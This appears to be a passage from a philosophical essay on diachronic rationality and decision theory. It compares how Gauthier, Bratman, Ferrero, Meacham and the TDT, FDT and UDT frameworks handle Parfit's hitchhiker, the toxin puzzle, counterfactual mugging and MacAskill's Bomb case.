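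Gauthier therefore concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on the agent's life, including any actions it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it, even if the agent would now do better by acting differently.

Gauthier thought that, in general, a person should honour an assurance if, when the time comes, he expects to do better by honouring it than he would have done by never giving it. If he offers $100 for something he could have had for $50, he should pay the $100, provided that he is still better off than if he had made no offer. But he does not have to keep every promise. Suppose he promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He may stay at home, because he would have done better to promise nothing and the friend will hardly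 mind.

The same test applies to plans. The woman with the toxin should drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting nothing, as she would have without the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both Gauthier and McClennen think she is rationally required to drink. The traveller should pay, because without her plan to pay she would have been left in the desert. Eve should refuse the next piece, because without a plan she would have taken them all.

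The test gives less support to a good plan that has turned out badly. Suppose someone is offered a bet on a fair coin that will win her $200 or lose her $100, for an average gain of $50. If she loses, paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never agreed to the bet, so by this test she has no reason to pay. If the other party can foresee this, she won't get the bet. MacIntosh (2022) attributes to Gauthier the general principle that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. Gauthier concedes that, because people deliberate from changing points of view, no account of their reasons can ensure that acting on them always makes their lives go as well as possible.

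Many philosophers don't accept his argument even when the plan has gone well. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that drinking becomes rational just because it was rational to form the intention. The woman with a million dollars in the bank can agree that her way of deliberating got her the money and still ask what she would gain by deliberating that way again this afternoon.

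### Regret and reconsideration

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, bases the authority of plans on human limitations. People don't have time to think everything through again at each step, and they need to coordinate with others and with themselves, so it makes sense for them to habitually leave their intentions alone. But he does not want them to follow a plan merely because it is a plan. His later work therefore adds a *no-regret condition*, under which an agent should stick to her plan in the face of temptation if, at the end, she would be glad she had stuck to it and would regret it if she had not.

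The woman on her coffee break meets this condition. Once the break is over she will again prefer one episode to two, so she should stop after the first. The woman with the toxin does not meet it, because if she doesn't drink she will spend the evening healthy and a millionaire, with nothing to regret. The traveller will not regret keeping her $1,000 either, if she cares only about her life and her money. Bratman's condition therefore supports resisting temptation without requiring anyone to drink toxin, which many people will count in its favour, but it gives the traveller no reason to pay.

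Eve's case is harder to classify. If she takes one piece more than she planned and then stops, she has nothing to regret. But if she changes her plan simply because she would now like one more piece, she will have the same reason to change it at the next offer, and she will regret the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies Bratman's condition in the same way to a similar puzzle, in which a man repeatedly accepts $10,000 for an imperceptible increase in an electric current until he is in agony.

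The philosopher Richard Holton asks when an agent should reopen the question. He describes a resolution as an intention that a person forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have later. If the woman on her break reconsidered after the first episode, she would decide to watch another, and that decision might be reasonable. Holton argues that it can also be rational for her not to reconsider, because she made the resolution expecting her view to shift. This case doesn't fit neatly under either binding or trusting. Nothing forces her to stop, but her earlier self relies on her to leave the question closed rather than to judge again whether she should stop.

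Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why the acting self's own view shouldn't determine what is rational for her, and criticises both Holton's and Bratman's answers. He proposes that a person who intends something expects her later self to be swept along by a story in which she carries it out. Holton's approach also seems less promising for the toxin than for the coffee break. The woman can think clearly about the toxin at midnight and knows what she would conclude in the afternoon, so she can hardly justify refusing to reconsider on the ground that temptation will have distorted her judgement.

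### Can a decision create a reason?

Suppose someone decides, for no good reason, to walk home through a storm. If her decision gave her a new reason to do it, that reason might be enough to make a foolish walk rational. Bratman called this *bootstrapping*, and it is an objection to any theory that lets people create reasons simply by deciding. Gauthier can answer it in the storm case, because the walker would have done better never to form her plan. In the toxin case he can cite the million dollars as the benefit of forming the plan, but the money has already been paid by the afternoon, when it is time to drink.

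One way to avoid bootstrapping is to deny that decisions create reasons. The philosopher John Broome compares decisions to beliefs. If someone believes one thing and sees that another follows from it, rationality requires her to believe the second or give up the first. The first belief may be false, so holding it doesn't give her a reason to believe the second. Likewise, rationality requires someone who has made a decision to carry it out or give it up. The walker can satisfy this requirement by changing her mind and calling a taxi. Unfortunately, the traveller can satisfy it too, by changing her mind at the cash machine.

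Broome replies that dropping a decision takes a moment's thought and that people usually carry out the decisions they don't drop. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, thinks this account makes a decision too much like a lit fuse, which keeps burning unless someone puts it out. He wants to explain how a person can be guided by her earlier decision and still be in rational control when she acts.

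His explanation is that the earlier self has done some of the later self's thinking for her. The later self can treat her memory of the decision as what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called an *exclusionary reason*, a reason to leave other considerations out of account. She is entitled to do this under four conditions:

- Her earlier self was not irrational when she decided.
- She is no better placed to decide now than she was then.
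- Her earlier self decided in the light of the cares and preferences that she has now.
- She would reach the same conclusion if she thought it through afresh in conditions as good as her earlier self enjoyed.

If she suspects that one of these conditions fails, she can set the decision aside and think again, whereas she would have to disable a device first. The decision only stands in for her earlier assessment of the case for the act, so it adds nothing to that case, which is how Ferrero avoids bootstrapping.

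Ferrero's account explains a good deal of ordinary trust. If the traveller will be exhausted when she reaches the city, she can choose a hotel beforehand and count on her later self to go there without comparing them all again. But if she follows CDT, her decision to pay the fare has no authority once she is in the city, because however clearly she thought about it there, she would conclude that she should keep the money. If she would independently judge that she should pay, her earlier decision only saves her from working it out again. Ferrero remarks that agents who always deliberated perfectly could do without decisions about the future. They could plan on the expectation that they would keep reaching the same conclusion.

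### When the later self wants something else

Gauthier's test seems to work for the coffee break too. If the woman had made no resolution, she would have watched nothing, and even after the first episode she prefers one to none. She should therefore keep her resolution and stop. Thoma thinks this argument fails, even if Gauthier is right about the farmers. Each farmer ranks the outcomes in the same way throughout, so one way of deliberating can be best for him by a fixed standard. The woman's ranking changes, and once she has seen the first episode, the best way of deliberating by her new ranking is one that lets her watch the second.

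In a later paper, Gauthier pointed out that a tempted person often still wants to resist the same temptation on other days. Even now, the woman would dislike a policy of always giving in, and he thought she should act on this steadier preference. Thoma answers that there is a policy she would like even better, which is to watch two episodes today and one on all other days. The aim of serving her preferences does not rule out this exception. If Gauthier says that people who allow themselves exceptions generally do worse, she can follow a rule against exceptions on all other days and still make one today.

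Thoma also rejects McClennen's idea that the earlier and later selves cooperate. If they are like separate people, the later self never agreed to anything. The later self is like a farmer who comes back from a rest to find that his neighbour has harvested his field without being asked. It might be nice of the farmer to return the favour, but if he doesn't care about being nice, he has no reason to. If the selves are stages of one person, that person has simply changed her mind. If the neighbour no longer wanted help, it would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping her.

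These objections assume that what is rational for the woman depends on her preferences at the moment she acts. Thoma is inclined to reject this assumption. Perhaps the woman wants throughout to get her work done, and for a few minutes her preferences misrepresent what she cares about. It is then rational for her to stop after one episode, but only because stopping gets her what she really wants, and her resolution adds no further reason. Thoma allows one exception, where a person's deeper concerns don't settle which of two preference rankings she should have. She may then have reason to stick with one of them, so that she doesn't end up with an option that is worse on both rankings, such as a coffee break with no television.

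None of this counts against the traveller's paying, because her preferences don't change. Gauthier's argument is strongest in her case, although Bratman's condition and Ferrero's account give her no reason to pay. She can grant that her willingness to pay got her out of the desert, but at the cash machine she must still decide whether to judge the payment by what it can still achieve or by the plan it belongs to.

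## Policies the later self judges correct

So far, the traveller has paid because of something her earlier self did, such as buying a device or making a plan. Yudkowsky thinks a better decision rule would make this unnecessary. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, he agrees with McClennen that a resolute agent does better than a sophisticated one, but thinks it is better still "to have no need of resoluteness". For that, the traveller needs a rule that gives the same answer in the city as in the desert, which would also save her the mental effort of holding herself to a plan.

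A causal decision theorist can reply that nothing needs correcting. A decision to pay gets the traveller a ride if she makes it in the desert and nothing if she makes it in the city. The two decisions have different effects, so it is unsurprising that she decides differently. Yudkowsky considers this reply for Newcomb's problem. He calls a dilemma *time-invariant* if an agent who takes a given action gets the same result whenever she decided on it. Newcomb's problem is time-invariant because the predictor foresees last-minute decisions as well as earlier ones. The hitchhiker's problem is too, if the driver is equally good at predicting both. A traveller who decides in the desert to pay and one who decides at the cash machine both end up alive and $1,000 poorer. If an agent would still pay to make the decision early, Yudkowsky concludes that her decision rule is at fault.

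Causal decision theorists will object that, although both travellers were rescued, only the first caused her rescue. Yudkowsky admits that his test does little to hide this disagreement. He judges agents by their outcomes, and someone who thinks it matters how agents get those outcomes has no reason to accept the test.

EDT fails it as well. In a puzzle Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who got the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Of earlier subjects, 90% of those who ate chocolate had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda. After drinking, an evidential decision theorist values chocolate ice cream at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000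 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. But if she could commit before drinking, her choice would not be evidence about which soda she would get. Chocolate would then be worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, so she would commit to vanilla.

Yudkowsky tried both puzzles on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. Three said they would take one box, and all three settled on vanilla, though one said chocolate first. A sample of four is very weak evidence, but Yudkowsky wanted a rule that recommends both one-boxing and vanilla, which neither CDT nor EDT does.

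### What the driver's prediction depends on

His proposal, *timeless decision theory* (TDT), starts from an example in which two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are both working out 123 × 456. If you see 56,088 on the first display, you know what the second one shows, although neither calculator affects the other. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky gives the unknown answer its own place in a diagram of causes and effects, with both displays depending on it. He treats decisions the same way. An agent's reasoning is also a computation, and someone else may run it or predict its result. The agent should therefore choose as though she controlled the result of that computation wherever it occurs.

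Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with Soares, is built on the same idea. They say that two things *subjunctively depend* on a function if both compute it. This covers more than cause and effect, but less than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo work out the same sum, their answers are linked in this way, even though neither causes the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

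The formal rules for CDT and FDT look much alike:

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(Act = *a*), *x*)

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

V is the value of the outcome, E is the agent's expectation of it, and *x* is what she has observed. The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that she sets something to a chosen value in her model of the world, works out what would change as a result, and leaves everything else alone. P stands for her beliefs, and G is a map of what depends on what, including what depends on the results of computations. (The FDT formula refers to the procedure that is computing it, but this does no harm, because a program can contain a description of itself.)

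A follower of CDT sets her physical act, while a follower of FDT sets the output of her decision procedure. The follower of CDT conditions on her observation, so once she knows she is in the city, she considers only cases in which she is there. The follower of FDT uses the observation only to identify which output she is setting, namely the one her procedure gives when she finds herself in the city.

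This is why she pays the driver, even if she never promised to. At the cash machine, she imagines that her procedure's output in the city is "keep the money". The driver predicted her choice from an accurate picture of that procedure, so in this imagined case the driver probably foresaw the refusal and drove off. If the output is "pay", the driver probably stopped. Paying therefore comes out as far ahead as it did in the desert, because she still considers the cases in which she was not rescued.

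The driver needn't reason as the traveller does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the traveller's way of deciding need only be an input to the driver's decision, much as in judging someone by her reputation. The soda, however, does not react to how anyone decides. A follower of FDT therefore imagines the same chance of having drunk the chocolate soda whichever ice cream she picks, and she eats vanilla for the extra $1,000. So she gives the same pair of answers as Yudkowsky's three friends.

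If the traveller's procedure outputs "pay" in the city, it does so as necessarily as 123 × 456 equals 56,088. So when she asks what would have happened if it had output "keep the money", she is supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Schwarz complains that they don't explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under these suppositions. The formula doesn't settle this, because it takes the map G as given, and nobody has a general method for drawing G.

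Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though its falsity may well be impossible. The agent also needs only an idea of how a prediction of her decision would differ if the decision did, not a complete theory of impossible suppositions. I think we can grant this for the hitchhiker, because we are told how well the driver predicts, but in real cases we are seldom given G.

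### Deciding without updating

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, reached a similar view by leaving out the updating of beliefs, a step most theories take for granted. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where Dai published his theory, it was partly a guess at TDT, whose details Yudkowsky had been slow to publish. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a computer program that receives everything it remembers and perceives as input and has to return an output. An ordinary agent would update her beliefs on the input and then pick the best act, but Dai's program keeps its original beliefs and picks the output that would be best *as a response to that input*, across all the worlds it thought possible at the start.

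People now call this version UDT 1.0. It is easiest to understand next to EDT. If *o* is what the agent observes, and E is her expectation by her prior beliefs, then the two rules are:

EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(U | I observe *o* and I do *a*)

UDT 1.0: choose the act *a* with the highest E(U | I do *a* if I observe *o*)

When the traveller is in the city, EDT averages only over cases in which she has been rescued, so keeping the money is worth $1,000 more than paying. UDT 1.0 also counts the cases in which the driver leaves her behind. These are much more likely if she is someone who would keep the money, so under UDT 1.0 she pays.

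An agent who doesn't update can still take evidence into account, as an example from Dai shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them out one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Her score depends on how much probability she gave to the colour that comes out. Suppose the first ball is red. An ordinary agent updates and says 4/9. An agent who follows UDT 1.0 looks for the best response to the input "the first ball was red" and also says 4/9. Her response to that input doesn't affect her score in the cases where the first ball was white, so she can leave those cases out when comparing her options. Not updating makes a difference only if what she would do in one situation affects how things go for her in another, as it does when a driver in the desert predicts what she would do in the city.

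In such cases, UDT asks more of an agent than Gauthier did. His test gave her no reason to pay after losing a favourable bet on a coin, even if the other party could foresee this and would refuse to bet with her. UDT requires her to pay, because by her prior a policy of paying is worth $50 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. (In counterfactual mugging, the puzzle that made UDT known, she first hears of the bet after losing it.)

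The same reasoning applies to threats. In LessWrong's example, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now only make her worse off, so under standard game theory she should let it go. Under UDT, she should carry it out if Bob was unlikely enough to steal from someone who carries out such threats, because she would rarely have to follow through. Readers who were glad to see the traveller pay may like this conclusion less.

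### One answer or a whole policy

UDT 1.0 finds the best response to one input at a time. Dai had assumed that this would produce the best overall policy, because the agent's decisions all come from the same program and so tend to be correlated. He later found cases where it might not.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a case in which an experimenter asks an agent to press a red button or a green one. He then erases her memory of the press, tells her that this is her second turn, and asks her to choose again. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. He explained all this at the start, and she still remembers the explanation.

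She should press green twice. Suppose, however, that she follows UDT 1.0 and, on her second turn, assigns probability *q* to having pressed green on her first, whatever she does now. Green is then worth 10*q* dollars and red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so green is better only if *q* is more than 1/3. If she thinks *q* is 1/5, green is worth $2 and red $4, so she presses red. If she reasoned the same way on her first turn, she pressed red then too, so she was right to expect it, and she leaves with $5 despite applying the rule correctly both times.

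She would do better if she believed her two choices were bound to match. Green would then be worth $10 and red $5. But UDT 1.0 does not guarantee that she believes this, because "this is your first turn" and "this is your second turn" are different inputs, and a program can respond to them differently. Demski and colleagues note that if the two turns looked exactly alike, a single response would cover both and UDT 1.0 would always choose green.

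Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is to choose all the responses together:

UDT 1.1: choose the policy π with the highest E(U | my policy is π), then do what π prescribes for *o*

The agent has four policies to compare. Green on both turns is worth $10, red on both is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. She picks the first. What she expects to do on her other turn no longer matters, because she isn't taking it as given. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) sets out both versions formally and points out that UDT 1.1 does its main calculation without using any input. An agent who remembers the result only has to look up what it prescribes.

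An agent may even need to coordinate her choices across different possible worlds. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent how it landed, and offers her $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have picked if it had landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two answers differ. Under UDT 1.0 she may take the $10 if her prior leads her to expect her simulated counterpart to take it, but under UDT 1.1 she always takes the $20. The two versions agree about the hitchhiker, since only her choice in the city matters. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that compares whole policies, but their paper uses the simpler version because the choice between them doesn't affect its examples.

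Eve's trouble with Satan's apple is a larger version of the button problem. If she treats each choice as independent of the others, UDT 1.0 has her take every piece. UDT 1.1 rules that policy out, but it can't pick a best one, because there is none. She could settle for any policy that is good enough, as Meacham allows in cases where no option is best. But if she chooses afresh at each offer, she may pick a slightly later stopping point every time and never stop. She avoids this if she picks one policy and keeps to it, but then she is relying on her earlier choice, which looks much like resoluteness. A rule can replace resolve only if the later self gets the same answer each time she applies it, even when several policies are equally good or none is best. The traveller doesn't face this difficulty, because her best policy is clear.

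### Meacham's cohesive rule

Meacham's rule for Eve, that an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, gives similar results without referring to programs. He called it *committal* decision theory in his 2009 draft and *cohesive* decision theory in the published paper. The later name is better because the agent need not have committed herself to anything.

Meacham starts with what he calls a *comprehensive strategy*. This is a policy that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her beliefs at the time, her utilities and the acts open to her. He scores each strategy as follows:

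CoEU(CS) = the sum, over all possible worlds *w*, of ic(*w* : CS) × iu(*w*)

Here iu(*w*) is the utility the agent initially gave to world *w*, and ic(*w* : CS) is the probability she initially gave to that world on the supposition that she follows strategy CS. She should perform the act that the highest-scoring strategy prescribes for the problem she faces. The supposition can be evidential or causal, so the rule has two versions. They disagree if Newcomb's predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, because on the causal version she should then still take both boxes.

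Unlike the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman, Meacham's rule doesn't require the agent to have made a plan, foreseen the situation or have any willpower. Suppose the traveller faints before the car arrives, and the driver, who knows her well, expects her to pay and so takes her to the city. The traveller wakes up beside the cash machine, having made no plan and given no assurance. Under the evidential version of the rule, she should still pay, because according to her initial beliefs, a strategy of paying in such situations made a rescue more likely.

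She can also act on new information. Her initial beliefs determine which strategy is best, but the acts it prescribes depend on what she believes now. For example, it can require her to pay the woman who drove her and ignore a stranger who claims to have done so.

The rule can also stop new information from doing harm. Meacham discusses a case by Arntzenius in which the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist then backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1 and losing $1 to losing $2. Over the series she can expect to lose $7. If she could have bound herself before hearing any predictions, she would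 have backed the Yankees every time and expected to win $7. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, she backs the Yankees every time without being bound.

A time-slice theorist may object that what is rational now can't depend on what someone believed long ago. Meacham has a second formula that meets this objection:

CoEU₂(CS) = the sum, over all the initial beliefs ic she might have had, of cr(ic) × [the sum, over all worlds *w*, of ic(*w* : CS) × u(*w*)]

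The second formula uses the agent's present utilities, u, and her present opinion, cr, about what her initial beliefs were, so it depends only on facts about her now. But it gives up some control over later selves whose tastes change. Suppose the beginning is the start of the woman's coffee break. Under the original formula she should stop after one episode, because that is what she wanted most at the time. The second formula ranks strategies by what she wants after the first episode, so under it she may watch another. Under both formulas the traveller should pay, since her wants stay the same.

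Neither formula allows for the chance that the agent won't follow the strategy. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but thinks she would probably start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule requires her to go, which Meacham considers an objection to the rule.

### Where the later self finds her reason

The traveller at the cash machine hands over $1,000 even though nobody can make her. Her reason for paying depends on the decision rule she follows.

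| Rule | What she compares | When she would keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| TDT and FDT | Possible outputs of her decision procedure | If the driver's prediction did not depend on that procedure |
| UDT | Responses (1.0) or whole policies (1.1), judged by her prior | If, by her prior, being someone who pays did not make rescue more likely |
| Cohesive decision theory | Whole strategies, judged by her initial beliefs | If a strategy of keeping it scored higher by those beliefs |

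These answers usually lead to the same act, but not always. Suppose a driver ignores how people decide and stops for anyone in good boots, because she has noticed that such travellers tend to pay. A traveller who follows FDT keeps her money, because the driver would have stopped for her boots whatever her decision procedure's output. An updateless agent who reasons about evidence as EDT does might pay if, under her prior, people who pay are also more likely to own good boots. According to LessWrong, UDT took this evidential approach while TDT stayed closer to CDT, and Dai does not endorse FDT's way of reasoning about impossible suppositions. He hopes instead for a theory of conditional probability that covers uncertainty about logic and mathematics, but no complete version exists yet. Parfit's driver went by blushes and tone of voice. It is hard to say whether that is more like reading someone's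 reasoning or more like looking at her boots, and applying FDT to the case requires an answer.

The cohesive rule avoids questions about the logic of programs, but it offers less explanation of why the later self should follow it. Some people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs when she could do what seems reasonable by her present ones. He replied that they were assuming "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends. If it means what the cohesive rule recommends, she is already doing what is reasonable by her present beliefs. He thinks we should accept the rule to the extent that it gives the right answers in particular cases. This is a fair defence against a charge of incoherence, but it won't persuade a traveller who thinks the right answer in her case is to keep the money.

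*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* suggests looking for the reason to pay outside decision theory, in something like cooperation with one's past self. The traveller could then agree that she should keep the money according to decision theory, and pay anyway. That may make paying easier to accept for people who find these theories absurd. But it gives up what Yudkowsky wanted, since her reason would again be something she owes to her earlier self. Thoma's objection to McClennen would then apply too, because a later self who doesn't care about cooperating would have no reason to pay.

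## Is following the policy rational, or only the result of a rational commitment?

Unlike the traveller at the cash machine, who has already received something for her money, the later self in *counterfactual mugging* has received nothing and never will. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $100, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $10 if it had landed tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for the $10. She first learns of this after the toss, when he explains the rules and truthfully tells her that the coin landed tails. She will never meet him again.

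If the predictor is always right, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Paying is still the better policy even if the predictor is right only 56 times in 100. After the toss, paying is worth −$10. Followers of CDT and EDT refuse, though they would have bound themselves to pay if they had known about the game before the toss. Gauthier's test also gives the agent no reason to pay, just as it gave her none after she lost the bet on a coin, but under UDT she should pay.

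An advocate of UDT who watches her pay will think that she did the right thing and was unlucky with the coin. A causal decision theorist might also think it good to be the kind of person who pays, but would call the payment itself a mistake produced by a good disposition. Both would have advised her to become such a person in advance. They disagree about whether she has any reason to hand over $10 now, knowing it will get her nothing. The answer matters to her earlier self, who can expect a rational later self to pay if paying is rational, but has to make sure that her later self makes the mistake if it is one.

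### A bomb in the box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which following the policy kills the agent, rather than losing her $10. She faces two open boxes and must take one. The right-hand box is empty, and she has to pay $100 to take it. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a live bomb in it, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. He put the bomb in the left-hand box if and only if he predicted that she would take the right-hand one. In a note, he explains that he predicted she would take the right-hand box. He gets only one prediction in a trillion trillion wrong. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her behaviour again, so she can't be protecting her reputation.

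Under FDT, she should take the left-hand box. If her decision procedure had that output, the simulation would have had it too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100 and live.

The predictor's error rate matters a great deal. Suppose he predicted what she would do *on seeing a bomb*, as Elias Schmied specifies in a later version of the puzzle. (It appears in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, which he published in July 2026.) Let ε be the error rate, and let D be the sum of money that she would think as bad to lose as her life. In advance, the two policies have these expected costs:

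Take the left-hand box: ε × D

Take the right-hand box: (1 − ε) × $100

With MacAskill's error rate, the first policy is cheaper unless D is more than about $100 trillion trillion. People routinely accept much greater risks of death to save $100, although one of Schmied's readers was sure they would still precommit to staying alive. If the predictor were wrong once in 100 times, the first policy would be cheaper only if D were below $9,900, and hardly anyone would choose it even in advance. So the case works only if the error rate is so low that an agent with the recommended policy would almost certainly never see the bomb.

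MacAskill thinks FDT fails here because it violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each option will get her should choose the option that gets her the most. He argues that we don't need a theory of expected utility to know this, and that any plausible decision theory should respect it.

Schwarz reaches a similar verdict about a less gruesome case in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which gives his reasons for recommending major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper when he refereed it for a philosophy journal. He imagines a blackmailer who wants $1 to keep quiet about a secret that would ruin the victim. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz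 calls this "insane", because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid that.

Not everyone will accept the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, however. The traveller at the cash machine also knows exactly what each option will get her, and she would be $1,000 richer if she kept her money, so anyone who thinks she should pay has already rejected the principle. MacAskill can still appeal to the case itself, since most people find it very hard to believe that a rational person would burn to death to save $100.

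### Judging the case from before the prediction

Demski replied to MacAskill that taking the left-hand box is optimal given the probabilities that define the problem. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent disposed to take it will do better than an agent who isn't. If she finds the bomb and complains about her policy, Demski thinks she is like a gambler who took a bet at those odds, lost, and now calls the bet foolish.

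On this view, we haven't fully described a decision problem until we have explained how agents come to face it. If MacAskill had described only a choice between burning and paying $100, with no predictor, a follower of FDT would pay. By adding the predictor, he added the much more likely outcome in which there is no bomb, and Demski wants to count that outcome when judging what the agent does. In terms of decision trees, Demski looks for the best plan for the whole tree and drops the requirement that it also be best from each later point. McClennen gave up separability in much the same way.

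MacAskill finds it odd to judge choices by a prior. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but, after tasting both kinds, prefers hummus. Judging her choice by her prior would seem to favor avocado. Demski answers that it would not, because the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "always choose avocado" by that same prior. This seems right, so MacAskill's objection has to rest on cases such as Bomb, where what someone does in one situation affects what happens in another.

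The comparison with the gambler is less convincing. A gambler who has lost usually has nothing left to decide, while the agent can still save her life by paying $100. The comparison would be closer if the gambler had lost and could slip out of the casino without paying. But that case amounts to counterfactual mugging, and we can grant that the bet was excellent without agreeing that he should stay and pay.

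Some defenders of FDT suggest instead that the agent shouldn't be so sure she is about to die. The predictor ran a simulation of her, and if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, she can't tell which of the two she is. If she is the simulation, taking the left-hand box does her no harm and saves the real agent $100. A commenter on LessWrong gave Schwarz a similar reply about blackmail, arguing that the person under threat may be only a hypothetical version of herself, and very probably is if she refuses to pay. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

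One commenter on MacAskill's essay, who defends UDT, concedes that the simulation argument doesn't work for an agent who cares only about herself. She can reason that if she is a simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she chooses. If she is real, the left-hand box will kill her, so she should take the right-hand one. UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without specifying which person in them is the agent.

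Someone objected that even this selfish agent would want to bind herself to the left-hand box before she opened her eyes. The defender of UDT agreed, but noted that she could reply that she had not in fact bound herself, and admitted not knowing how to answer her unless such selfish values are somehow mistaken. This concession is significant because much of UDT's appeal comes from moving directly from "I would have bound myself to do this" to "I should do this", and this agent can accept the first and apparently reject the second without making any error.

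### Does her reason depend on how the predictor works?

Under FDT, the later self has her own reason to follow the policy, because she should act as though she were determining the output of a procedure on which the prediction also depended. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that if we grant this shared dependence in Newcomb's problem, taking one box must be right. MacAskill doubts that we can often grant it.

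Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and that the predictor only checks where people come from. He isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so under FDT she should apparently take both boxes. Yet his predictions are still better than chance, and the case for taking one box never seemed to MacAskill to depend on how the predictor makes them. Demski answers that perhaps she should take both boxes if the prediction is this crude. If 10% of Scots learned to choose as they do from the same fairy tale, her choice might be partly linked to theirs, though probably not closely enough to change the prediction. MacAskill thinks that a theory that stops recommending one-boxing so easily has lost much of its motivation.

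MacAskill also imagines a series of cases that starts with a simple physical process, such as a lesion, which tends to influence how people choose and to determine whether there is money in the box. The process gets slightly more complicated with each case until it is a predictor. Somewhere along the series FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference. Demski replies that every theory has such switches, because a tiny change can raise one option's expected utility above another's. But in those switches the two options have almost the same expected utility, so it hardly matters which the agent picks, whereas at MacAskill's switching point the difference could be close to a million dollars. An agent who is unsure whether the process counts as running her procedure could at least change her estimate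 gradually along the series.

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about which procedure a physical system is running. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It may be working out the sum and then reversing the sign, or it may be doing just what ours does, but in a country where people write positive numbers with a minus sign. MacAskill thinks which of these it is doing depends entirely on how we interpret the display. If the same is true of the predictor's simulation, whether the agent should take one box or two depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

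Demski accepts that this is a serious challenge but thinks we need such facts anyway. For example, if suffering consists in a certain kind of computation, there must be a fact about whether an animal's brain is carrying it out. People who hold this view of the mind therefore have a reason to hope that the problem has a solution. Meacham's rule and the evidential form of UDT are less exposed to these objections because they need only the probability of a prediction given a policy. But according to Schmied, Meacham's rule also makes it rational to burn to death in the bomb case, so a better account of the predictor would not remove the main difficulty.

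### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Someone who would take the right-hand box can still think it good to be someone who would take the left. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats have no effect on him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational even though what the man does under its influence is irrational.

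People call this *rational irrationality*. MacAskill thinks the phrase is misleading, because the disposition is rational and the act is not, so no single thing is both. He favours a "global" version of CDT, which judges acts, dispositions, rules and characters separately, each by its own expected effects. Under this theory, the traveller is right to become someone who pays, but wrong to pay. MacAskill compares this to chess, where a player wins only by checkmate but plays better if she follows rules such as not bringing her queen out too early.

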